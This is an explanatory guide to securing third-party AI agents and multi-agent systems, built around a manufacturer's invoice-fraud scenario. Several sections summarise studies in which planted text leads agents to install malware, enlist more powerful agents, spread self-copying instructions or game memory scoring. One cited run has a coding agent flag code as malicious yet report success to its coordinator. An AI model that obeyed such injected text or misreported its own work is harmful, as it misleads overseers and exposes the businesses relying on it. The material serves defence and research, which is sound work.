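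Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills, the largest set so far, and compared the scanners. Scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

The researchers then checked whether the skills in 2,887 flagged cases made sense as part of the GitHub projects around them. A skill that runs system commands looks less suspicious in a project for managing servers, for example. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but it can't give a true error rate, because nobody knows for certain which skills were malicious. An attacker could also pass the check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill. The result also doesn't cover ClawHub, the marketplace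 where Koi found so many malicious skills, because skills there have no surrounding project to examine.

Most alarms are false partly because malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches all 20 but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It raises 20 true alarms and 998 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore enough reason for a buyer to read the skill, but not to accuse its author. A clean result from one scanner is also weak evidence that a skill is safe, because the scanners agree so little.

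### Pinning against prompt patching

Pinning would have protected customers from the bad versions of postmark-mcp and TanStack's packages, but it also keeps old faults in place. A company that pinned an email assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak could still be attacked by anyone able to send it an email, even after the supplier had released a fix. The release may even increase the risk for customers who delay updating, because attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

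One compromise is to wait a set time before installing an update, so that other people can discover problems first. The database entry for postmark-mcp appeared after nine days, so a seven-day wait would have been too short, but 14 days would have been enough. Waiting only helps if someone else examines the update in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages, though they probably pay more attention to popular ones than to a connector that only a few firms use.

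How long the manufacturer should wait before installing an update depends on what the update is for. If a malicious update and an exploited flaw would do about the same damage, waiting makes sense when it is more likely to expose a malicious update than to give someone time to exploit an unfixed flaw. When an update only adds a feature, there is almost no chance of such an exploit, so the manufacturer loses little by waiting. When attackers are already using a flaw, further attacks during the wait are probably far more likely than the discovery that the update is malicious, so the manufacturer should install the fix that day. There seem to be no good public estimates of either probability, so the manufacturer has to judge each case roughly.

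Attackers can also disguise malicious code as an urgent update. Koi's first count of malicious skills included 28 that posed as tools for updating software, and later finds included fake security scanners. Before installing an urgent fix, the manufacturer should confirm it on the supplier's own security page or with the contact named in its inventory. It can then check the signature and provenance, run a few of the joint tests, and install the fix on one machine first. It can do all of this within a few hours.

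The manufacturer can do this for its own purchasing agent. It can't pin the invoice reader, because the start-up decides which version runs on its servers. But the manufacturer can ask whether the start-up pins its own components, how long it waits before updating them, and whether it tells customers about changes in advance, including a change of model.

### An update that changes one description

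Suppose the invoice reader sends its reports through a connector from an independent developer. The connector has a tool for reporting a change of bank, and the model reads the tool's description for instructions. The original description includes an instruction to mark each change as "requested". The manufacturer has set the bank-details agent to hold changes marked "requested" until someone has telephoned the supplier, and to apply changes marked "confirmed".

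The developer then updates the description, instructing the model to write "confirmed" whenever the change arrives with an invoice. The program code stays the same, and the developer may only have wanted to save customers time. But a fraudster can now get past the telephone check by sending a false invoice.

Whether a check notices depends on where the description is stored.

| Check | The description is inside the package | The connector's server sends it at each connection |
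|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Misses the change | Misses the change |
| Pinned version | Keeps the old text until someone approves the update | Misses the change |
| Hash of the program code only | Misses the change | Misses the change |
| Hash of the whole package | Notices | Misses the change |
| Signature | Passes, because the developer signed the update | Misses the change |
| Provenance | Passes, and records where the update came from | Misses the change |
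| Bill of materials | Lists a new version number | Misses the change |
| Saved copy of each description | Notices | Notices |
| Repeated test with a change of bank | Probably notices | Probably notices |

Most of the checks fail in the last column because they examine the package, which hasn't changed. Comparing against a saved copy works because it covers the text the model receives. When the reviewer approves the connector, a program saves each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and calculates a hash of them. It does the same whenever the agent connects, before the model sees the list of tools. If a hash differs, the program withholds that tool and shows a person the old and new text side by side. The comparison has to run on the agent's own connection, since a malicious server could send the reviewer one description and the agent another.

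This will also stop the agent when a developer corrects a spelling mistake. Letting small edits through automatically would be risky because the dangerous edit here is only a few words long. A company with hundreds of tools could reduce the work by requiring human review only for tools that can lead to a payment or a change of records.

The manufacturer can't run the comparison itself, because the reader connects to its tools from the start-up's servers. It can ask the start-up to run it and to show the record of the most recent change to a description. It can also email an invoice with a change of bank to its test account each week and check whether the word "requested" still appears in the report. This weekly test would catch the update, but only because the analyst knew which word to look for.

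None of these checks would reliably detect a change in what the server does with the reports if the developer left the description the same. The server can misuse anything it receives, so the start-up should send it only the supplier's name and the proposed account number from the invoice.

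## Setting identity and access for a third-party agent

No check catches every bad component, and the damage from those it misses depends largely on the agent's access. The invoice reader got its access when someone in accounts payable clicked "Allow" on the day the manufacturer subscribed. That click gave the start-up a token, a string of characters that opens the shared mailbox and never expires.

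### How an agent proves who it is

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. If three agents share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed a record, or lock out one without locking out the others. If an agent works under an employee's account, its actions are equally hard to tell from the employee's.

An agent usually proves its identity with a private and a public key, as a signature on a code package does. In a simple version, the service sends a random number, the agent signs it with its private key, and the service verifies the signature. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation the service trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular agent. The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, for calls between agents.

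Authenticating an agent by its key proves only that the caller holds that key. An agent following a prompt injection still has the key and will pass the check.

### How an agent shows what it may do

Much business software manages permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. For the invoice reader, it works like this:

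1. The start-up's software sends a member of staff to the email provider's sign-in page, with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. She signs in and approves the list.
3. The email provider issues an access token to the start-up.
4. The reader sends the token with each request for mail.
5. The email provider checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scopes cover the request.

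Many access tokens expire after about an hour. The provider often issues a refresh token as well, so that staff don't have to sign in again, and the start-up can use it to get new access tokens for months. A short expiry therefore gives little protection if a thief steals both tokens.

An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. The provider can prevent this by binding the token to a key, so that each request also needs a fresh signature made with the agent's private key. But a thief who controls the start-up's server can make it sign requests, and a start-up that stores the key beside the token may lose both at once.

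Tokens also have to record whom an agent is acting for. Suppose the purchasing agent approves a payment on the finance manager's behalf. If it forwarded her token, whoever received it could do anything she can do. With token exchange, the agent presents her token to the sign-in service and gets a new one that works only at the payment system and for this task. The new token can name both the manager and the agent, so the payment log shows who acted for whom.

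These techniques are older than AI agents, but the standards for applying them to agents are unfinished. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation, which proposed a project but set no requirements. NIST doesn't seem to have finished a standard yet. MCP's June 2025 specification uses OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web. A server that uses it must reject tokens issued for a different service and must not pass the agent's token on. But authorisation is optional, so a connector can comply with MCP without checking tokens. The manufacturer should ask the start-up which version its connectors follow and what happens when a request arrives without a token.

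### Why delegated authority should only narrow

When one agent passes a task to another, the second should never gain rights that the first didn't have. If P(A) is the set of things agent A may do for a task, and P(A→B) is what B may do when A passes the task on, the rule is P(A→B) ⊆ P(A).

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) limit what an agent can do with a delegated task. When agent A delegates to agent B, B gets only the rights that both agents hold, or P(A) ∩ P(B). For example, if a purchasing agent asks another agent to check whether the account number on an invoice matches the supplier's record, the second agent can read that record only if both agents have the right to read it.

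| Step | The agent's usual rights | Its rights for this task |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent starts the task | Read invoices, read supplier records, approve payments | The same |
| It asks the bank-details agent to compare the numbers | Read invoices, read supplier records, edit bank details | Read invoices, read supplier records |
| The bank-details agent asks the invoice reader for the number on the invoice | Read invoices | Read invoices |

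The bank-details agent can't edit anything during this task, because the purchasing agent had no right to edit and so couldn't pass one on.

This can be inconvenient, since people often call a specialist agent because it can do something the caller can't. For example, the purchasing agent couldn't get a wrong account number corrected, even when the correction was genuine. The request would have to come from someone with the right to edit bank details.

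Tripathi and colleagues treat other limits similarly. The smaller of two budgets and the stricter security profile apply, and if any agent along the path needs human approval for an action, the whole path needs it. They prove that the result is never looser than either agent's policy and no stricter than the two policies together require.

When an agent passes work to several others at once, it has to reserve a share of its budget for each, because taking the smaller budget doesn't limit their combined spending. An agent with $10,000 left could call two agents, each with a limit of $10,000, and together they could spend $20,000. It could instead reserve $6,000 for one and $4,000 for the other, as long as the shares plus whatever it keeps don't exceed $10,000. Tripathi and colleagues discuss running costs, but the same arithmetic works for payment limits.

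A program outside the model enforces the rules. The model may propose any action, and the program then checks the user's role, the agent's list of tools, the type of data, the remaining budget and any approval. It allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. But the program can be only as reliable as the facts it receives:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(facts wrong) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | facts right)

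The proofs cover only the last term. If someone has labelled the tool for editing bank details as "read-only", the program can apply every rule correctly and still allow the edit. Tripathi and colleagues report that, in their own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke policy, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. This suggests the method can work, but other companies' labels may be less accurate.

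The narrowing rule would stop the $8,000 fraud only if the software treated the reader's report as a request. The reader has no right to edit bank details, so a request from it couldn't lead to an edit. If the bank-details agent instead treats the report as information and decides to edit under its own authority, nobody has delegated anything and the rule doesn't apply.

### Whose rights to check, and when

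The procurement agent in the six agencies' example became a confused deputy because an attacker with no right to alter contracts could send it carefully worded requests to alter them. If the contract system checks only whether the agent may alter contracts, every such request passes.

The agencies also describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to any part of the company's computers. An insider who isn't on the privileged IT staff asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Under the intersection rule, it would have had only the insider's rights for that request, and the deletion would have failed.

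The agencies recommend having a central policy service check identity and permission for every request. In another of their examples, a customer-support agent includes a scheduling component from an outside firm and receives broad access when it starts up. An attacker takes over the component, and because the agent keeps relying on the permission decision it stored at startup, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would also have caught the buying agent that was still working to its old $20,000 limit.

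Frequent checks don't help if they check the wrong thing. The procurement agent would have passed a fresh check before every contract change, because the company had given it too much access and the check didn't cover who was behind the request.

Checking every request also adds delay, and if the policy service fails, the agents that depend on it have to stop. A reasonable compromise is to reuse a decision for a minute or two when an agent is only reading harmless data, and to require a new one for every payment or change to a record.

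### What signed delegation records can show

After a fraud, the manufacturer and the start-up may disagree about what the invoice reader reported and who gave it the task. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed records that would settle both points. The software that hosts an agent calculates a hash of each output. Using a key that the model never holds, it signs the hash together with the time, an expiry date, a single-use number and a reference to the agent that passed on the task.

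Someone checking a chain of records would:

1. Look up each host's public key in a list of approved organisations and confirm that nobody has cancelled it.
2. Verify each signature and expiry date.
3. Calculate the hash of the output they received and compare it with the signed one.
4. Confirm that no single-use number has appeared before.
5. Follow the references back to the first agent, and confirm that the number of records matches the signed length of the chain.
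6. Wherever a task passed between two organisations, check that both of them signed the handoff.

The last step protects against stolen keys by requiring both organisations to sign each handoff. If only the organisation receiving the task signed, a thief with the start-up's key could create a record claiming that the manufacturer's purchasing agent had requested a report, and every other check would pass. Liu and Yu show that two common single-signature designs accept this forgery. Their design rejects it because the thief doesn't have the manufacturer's key. The drawback is that the manufacturer's signing service has to be online for each handoff, or the task stops.

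Liu and Yu tested three designs with 27,000 altered chains, and their software accepted none. This shows that the software carries out the listed checks, but it doesn't rule out new kinds of attack. In 30 live tasks, the double-signed records raised the average time from about 771 to 813 milliseconds. All the services ran on one computer, so delays between two real companies would be longer.

A valid record doesn't show that an output was true, safe or compliant with anyone's policy. If a fraudster's email leads the reader to report a false change of bank, the start-up's software will sign the false report with a valid signature. The records also can't expose two organisations that collude, and a checker who hasn't heard that a key was cancelled will still accept it. The records help the manufacturer establish responsibility after a loss, but it needs other controls to prevent one.

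### Three thefts of credentials from suppliers

A thief who wants access to many companies can attack a supplier that holds tokens or keys for all of them.

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. SecurityWeek reported that Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account, which an attacker used between March and June 2025 to download code and add a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the account.

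*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from a separate feature, Drift Email, to read a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same companies.

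Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. Google later revoked the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. Customers also had to replace any passwords in the exported data, which revoking Drift's tokens did not protect.

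The second theft reached Vercel, a web-hosting company, through an AI product it hadn't bought. Context.ai offered an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. In March 2026, Context.ai stopped an intruder in its cloud systems, told one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens, which can remain valid after a server is shut down.

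According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys. The attacker could read the ones that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive". Vercel told the affected customers to replace them and later found a few more compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October.

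The two companies agree on the intruder's main route, though each points to the other's mistake. How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less clear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found that password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, which may have given the intruder a way in. A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, but a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor.

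OpenCode Console stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, so members can use the models without seeing the keys. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was retiring. In an email to users quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the company said the saved keys "may have been exposed". The next morning, OpenCode emailed the affected users, 1.4% of the total, and told them to revoke their keys.

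The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that deleting a key from Console doesn't revoke it. A thief can keep using a copy at the owner's expense until the model provider revokes it, and a spending limit in Console won't help because the thief's requests don't go through Console. Several users reported unexpected charges, including one who put his losses at $1,700. OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone copied or used the keys. It said the breach was "related to a large-scale distillation attack" (an attempt to collect a model's answers in bulk to train a rival) but didn't explain how.

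None of these accounts describes anyone tricking a language model. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News on the Vercel case, says attackers keep stealing the tokens small suppliers hold for their customers. He thinks agents make this worse because their suppliers tend to be young companies with broad access and immature security.

### Narrowing the invoice reader's token

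The manufacturer's inventory lists the invoice reader as able to read the shared mailbox, which is all the product does. When the analyst looks up the token's scopes, she finds that it also allows sending and deleting mail. The inventory should list everything the token permits, because anyone who steals the token could use all of those permissions.

She replaces it with a read-only token that covers one folder and expires after an hour. A mail rule copies new invoices into the folder, and another removes them after a month. Some email systems can't limit a token to a folder, but a separate mailbox for invoices has the same effect.

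| | Permanent token for the whole mailbox | One-hour, read-only token for one folder |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can read | Everything in the mailbox, perhaps 250,000 messages from five years | About 400 invoices from the past month |
| What a thief can change | Delete warnings and send email from the company's address | Nothing |
| How long the access lasts | Until someone notices and revokes it | Up to an hour, unless the thief can renew it |
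| What the thief could do next | Reset passwords for services that use this address, or ask customers for money | Use real names and amounts in a convincing false invoice |

The time limit is the least certain of these gains. In the Drift case the attacker took refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so an hourly expiry alone might not have stopped the thefts. The start-up also needs a way to renew the reader's token, and a thief who stays inside its systems can use it too. If renewal required a key that the start-up can't export from secure hardware, the thief would have to stay inside those systems to keep renewing the token, and someone might notice. The folder and read-only limits hold even if the thief can renew the token indefinitely.

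The analyst also has to revoke the old token at the email provider, and should then try it to make sure it fails.

The new token doesn't prevent the $8,000 fraud. Someone with no token can still email a false invoice, and a thief who controls the reader can still send a false report to the bank-details agent.

### Supplier maturity or possible harm

The manufacturer still has to decide how much access to give each agent. One rule is to give more access to agents from mature suppliers. Another is to base access on the harm a failure would do, whoever the supplier is.

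There are good reasons to consider a supplier's maturity when setting its agent's access. A careless supplier is probably more likely to lose a token, and a company that ignored maturity would give an unknown start-up the same access as a firm that had repaired and reported its faults for years. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend scoring how far each agent can be trusted and lowering the score after unusual behaviour. Giving good suppliers more access also gives the others a reason to improve.

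A vendor's maturity affects how likely a failure is, but not how much it would cost. Suppose a false change of bank details by a mature vendor's agent could redirect a $200,000 payment, while a folder of invoices leaked by a start-up's agent would cost $10,000 to deal with. The mature vendor would have to be 20 times less likely to fail for the expected losses to be equal. There seems to be no published evidence that maturity scores can identify a difference that large.

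Possible harm is easier to judge, because the manufacturer knows its own payments and records better than it knows a supplier's security. The agencies also advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. But a rule based only on harm would let a supplier with a terrible record read the invoice folder because each leak was small enough to tolerate, even though ten such leaks a year add up. The rule also relies on a good estimate of indirect harm, and the invoice reader first looked harmless because its indirect harm was underestimated.

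It is better to set the limit on an agent's access according to the harm it could cause, and to lower that limit for poor maturity but not raise it for good maturity. Tripathi and colleagues make the same distinction in their system, where a higher security profile brings stricter checks but never grants access by itself.

| Agent | Most access, given the possible harm | If the supplier's security is weak |
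|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read one folder | Receive only invoices that staff forward |
| Bank-details agent | Propose changes for staff to confirm by telephone | Switch the agent off and edit records by hand |
| Purchasing agent | Approve up to $10,000, to accounts that haven't recently changed | Staff approve every payment until the company fixes its own agent |
| Sales agent | Submit quotes to one queue under its own account | Accept quotes only from a named person |

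The bank-details vendor's record can't justify dropping the telephone check, because the bank may be unable to recover a $200,000 payment. The vendor may well object that it faces a stricter control than the start-up despite having better certificates. Its record could justify looser controls where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as letting the agent correct a supplier's postal address without approval.

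## Handling messages between agents that should not fully trust each other

Once the parts supplier's sales agent has its own account, the manufacturer can tell which quotes come from it, but not what the agent read before writing them. If a fraudster's email has misled the agent, its next quote will still arrive from the right account with a valid signature. Authentication shows who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. The sender may still have been tricked, may have made a mistake, or may be working for a dishonest company.

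The same thing can happen inside one company. In the $8,000 fraud, the invoice reader really did send the false report, and the bank-details agent wrongly treated the report's source as a reason to believe it.

### Whether models obey other agents more readily

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack used one of three routes to try to make an agent with command-line access install malware.

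| Route | How the request arrived | Models that complied at least once | Share of model-and-wording pairs that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone typed it to the agent | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| Document | The agent found it as hidden text while answering an ordinary question | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | A first agent read the hidden text and passed the request to a second, which had the command line | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

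The third column overstates how easily the attacks succeeded. The researchers tried six wordings up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if even one of those up to 18 runs succeeded. The last column, counted from their detailed results, shows how many of the 108 model-wording pairs led to at least one success. By this measure, requests from another agent worked much more often than hidden text in a document, but only slightly more often than requests from a user.

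Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models refused every request they found in a document, but carried one out when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because it changed more than the sender. The text hidden in the document used false urgency and other tricks that a model might recognise as signs of an attack. The first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent saw none of those signs. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A cleaner test would send the same words to the same agent and change only the stated sender.

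Either explanation is a problem for the manufacturer. Even if models have no special trust in each other, one agent can make a suspicious request look ordinary.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports a similar effect in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. A user asked the group to look at a web page that contained a false error message. The agent that read the page reported the error, and the group ran the attacker's code while trying to fix it. Depending on the set-up, this attack worked in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models. Older kinds of injected text almost never worked.

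GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but groups of agents built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then told it to run the code. Reports between agents therefore need a place for concerns as well as results.

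These figures come from default settings and models from 2024, and they vary a lot with the method of delivery. Attacks on MetaGPT succeeded in 45% of attempts when delivered through the web page, but in only 3% when delivered through a similar local file.

Newer models resist planted text much better, but Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 don't compare how it responds to a document and to a request from another agent, so they don't show whether the gap between the two has closed. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, which used models from 2026, agents sometimes passed on an outsider's text and sometimes warned each other about manipulation, but the trial report gives no success rates.

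The manufacturer's analyst can run the cleaner test herself in the isolated copy by sending the bank-details agent the same request from an employee's account, inside a document, and from the invoice reader's account, then comparing the results over 20 or 30 tries.

### A weak agent that enlists a stronger one

Default settings can create this problem. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported that agents in Now Assist, the AI part of ServiceNow's business software, could find and call on each other by default. An attacker with little access could plant an instruction in a record and wait for a colleague's agent to read it. That agent could then enlist a more powerful one to copy or change data the attacker couldn't reach, because the agents worked with the rights of the colleague who had started the task.

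ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. That leaves customers to fix the problem by changing the settings, for example by separating powerful agents from those that read outsiders' text and requiring a person to supervise the powerful ones. The manufacturer should therefore ask the vendor of its bank-details agent which other agents can call on it by default.

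### Instructions that spread

Planted text can also tell an agent to copy that text into its output, so that the next agent receives it too. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the planted text, and later agents summarised and edited its work. The researchers paired 120 ordinary user requests with three attack aims, such as getting the last agent to show the user a scam.

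A self-copying instruction succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the conversation, because one agent that failed to pass it on would break the chain. When every agent could see the whole conversation, the instruction had several chances to reach each of them. An instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Limiting what each agent sees helps, but it didn't stop self-copying instructions.

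GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not clearly safer than GPT-3.5. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the attacker's instruction, whereas GPT-3.5 more often garbled it or did nothing. But when GPT-4o followed the instruction, it copied the text accurately and carried out its part well.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which pairs of agents held conversations and remembered them. Each agent scored its memories for importance and recalled only the top three. One agent started with the planted instruction. The instruction soon died out when the agents scored it low and stopped recalling it. When the planted text also told the scoring model to give it the top score, the instruction reached every agent by about the fifth turn in a town of 10 and by about the eleventh in a town of 50. This is a good reason to have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide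 how much of an outsider's text an agent remembers.

The manufacturer's invoice reader sends the purchasing agent only a name, an amount and a due date, which leaves little room for a self-copying instruction. The risk would increase if the bank-details agent's entries in the supplier records included a written reason for each change, because any agent that later read a record would also read the reason.

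### Fixed message formats

A fixed format replaces free text with a set list of fields. For a quote, these could be a part number from a shared catalogue, a quantity, a price, a currency and a delivery date. A program checks each field before any model sees the message, and rejects the message if a field is missing or extra.

Lupinacci and colleagues provide a little evidence that narrow inputs help. They repeated their attacks on three models with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. Harmful commands still got through when a user or a document supplied them, but when another agent passed them on, the receiving agent took only the network address it needed and dropped the rest in every case. This protection disappeared with a tool whose options could start other programs. A model chose what to drop in this test, so a program with a fixed rule should be more dependable.

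Suppliers often have something to say that doesn't fit a fixed format. For example, a supplier may offer a price only if the manufacturer accepts two part-deliveries, and that condition is lost if the format has no field for it. Adding a "comments" field brings back the free text that the format was meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is to keep the field but show it only to staff.

A fixed format also fails when two companies read the same field differently. Suppose the manufacturer needs 5,000 rubber seals and counts them in packs of ten, so its purchasing agent asks for 500. The supplier's sales agent counts single seals and replies with a quantity of 500, a unit price of $4.00 and a total of $2,000. Every field has the right type, and the total is correct on either reading. The manufacturer normally pays $40 a pack, so an agent looking for the lowest price would accept at once. The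 supplier would then ship 500 seals, leaving the manufacturer 4,500 short.

Comparing the price with past orders would catch an error this large but might miss a smaller one, such as confusing a US ton with a metric tonne, which is about 10% heavier.

Dates cause the same trouble. A delivery date of 04/07/2027 means 4 July to a British company and April 7 to an American one. Both are valid dates, so the check passes. The same ambiguity affects 132 days of the year, which are the first 12 days of each month except those where the day and month have the same number. On the 221 days that fall after the twelfth of a month, a mismatch produces an error because no month has a number above 12. A test message dated 25 July would therefore expose the problem, but one dated 5 May would not.

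The two companies can prevent most of this by writing dates as 2027-07-04 and giving the unit and pack size their own fields. For large orders, the manufacturer can also send back its interpretation, such as "5,000 single seals, delivered by 4 July 2027", and wait for the supplier to confirm. Confirmation adds an exchange to each large order, and both companies have to keep the format up to date.

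### Labels that record where data came from

An origin label shows the receiving agent where information came from. Lee and Tiwari tried a simple version, in which software put the sending agent's name in front of each message. By itself, this reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. A model can still follow instructions in text that is labelled as coming from another agent.

Labels worked better when combined with other defences. Adding an instruction never to alter the user's request cut the attacks' success rate to 3%. Adding a special symbol to mark agents' text stopped every attack. But the symbol alone had also stopped every attack at first, until the researchers changed the attack and got through 76% of the time. They tested only handwritten attacks and warn that computer-generated ones can get past defences like these.

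A label is more dependable when a program enforces it. The program could attach "outside text" to everything the invoice reader takes from an email, and refuse any change to a supplier record that is based on text with that label, regardless of how the model assesses the email.

Labels are harder to assign when an agent combines sources. If the purchasing agent compares an outsider's quote with the company's own order history, its recommendation depends on both. The safe rule is to give the result the label of its least trusted input. But after a few steps almost everything carries the outside label, and the agents can do very little without help. The company therefore needs a way to raise a label, such as having an employee confirm a particular account number. Each confirmation should apply only to the value confirmed, not to the rest of the message.

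Labels can also disappear between companies. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that A2A doesn't carry identity from one delegation to the next, so an agent knows only its immediate caller. If the sales agent gets its delivery dates from a freight company's agent, the manufacturer sees only the sales agent's name. The manufacturer can require the supplier to fill in an origin field, but it then relies on the supplier to do so honestly.

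### Reader agents and rewording

Another defence divides the work between two agents. A reader agent, which has no power to act, receives the outsider's text and fills in a fixed set of fields. A program checks the fields, and the agent that can act sees only the checked values. An instruction hidden in the text may take over the reader agent, but that agent can only enter false values.

The division protects the acting agent from instructions, but false values can still do a lot of damage, so something else has to check the facts. The manufacturer's invoice reader is already a reader agent of this kind, and its false report was enough to redirect $8,000. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same weakness without an attacker. One agent extracts the wrong customer number, and the next assumes it is valid and looks up the wrong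 person's account.

It also requires an extra model call for each message and makes the acting agent less flexible. If the purchasing agent needs to check whether a price includes freight and there is no field for this, it can't go back to the email. Someone has to add the field or answer by hand.

A looser version of the same idea is to have a separate model reword each message before the acting agent sees it, in the hope that planted instructions won't survive. This probably makes it harder for the instructions to spread, since some of Lee and Tiwari's attacks failed when a model copied the instruction incompletely. But the rewording model could follow the hostile text it reads, and it may change a figure by mistake or remove the odd phrasing that would have warned the next agent. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the request had lost its suspicious wording by the time it reached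 the second agent, and it succeeded more often than the original text did in a document. Rewording is therefore a poor choice for quotes and invoices, where fixed fields are available, but it is more useful for long reports that can't be reduced to fields.

### Fresh authorisation

For requests that could do serious harm, the receiving agent can ignore any approval cited in the message and ask for new approval, which has to come by a different route. If the invoice reader reports that a manager has agreed to a change of bank, the bank-details agent should check with the manager or with the system that records her decisions.

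The main drawback of human approval is that it demands people's attention. Nguyen and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which reviewers get so many requests that they start approving them without looking. Groups of agents make this worse because five agents working on one task may each ask for permission. An approval screen can also show the first agent's request without showing what the other agents will do as a result. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to help build their list of threats and had an expert review it, so the list identifies possible problems but doesn't measure how often they occur.

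Suppose the manufacturer receives 60 quotes a week and a buyer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take three hours, and she would probably be skimming by the end. If only four lead to large orders or changes to a record, she could check those properly in 12 minutes. One screen should show the whole action, including the old value, the new value and what will follow. If she doesn't answer in time, the request should fail. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if a system approves requests automatically after a delay, an attacker could exploit it by submitting one late on a Friday.

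### Six grounds for trusting an unknown agent

The manufacturer knows the parts supplier and can telephone it, but it has no history with an agent that answers a public request for quotes. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol, reports that Hu and Rong sort the possible grounds for trust between agents into six types: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The table applies them to an unknown seller.

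| Ground | What the manufacturer relies on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential it can check, usually from a third party | A trade body signs a statement that the agent belongs to a registered company | A registered company can still be dishonest or have a misled agent |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | The agent lists "industrial seals" among its products | Lying costs nothing |
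| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | Secure hardware confirms which program the seller is running | The right program can still act on false information |
| Stake | Money the seller loses if it cheats | The seller leaves a deposit with the marketplace | The deposit may be smaller than the gain from cheating |
| Reputation | Other customers' experience | 300 buyers have rated the agent highly | The buyers may be fake |
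| Constraint | Limits on what the seller can do | The manufacturer pays only after delivery | The seller can still waste time or fail to deliver |

Reputation is the easiest of these to overrate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents and feedback about them on public blockchains. A single feedback record could fabricate a reputation, and posting one cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. At least 98.7% of records on the three blockchains studied had neither proof that the reviewer had paid for anything nor a link to a task. The study recommends giving more weight to feedback backed by settled payments and limiting the influence of reviewers funded by the same source.

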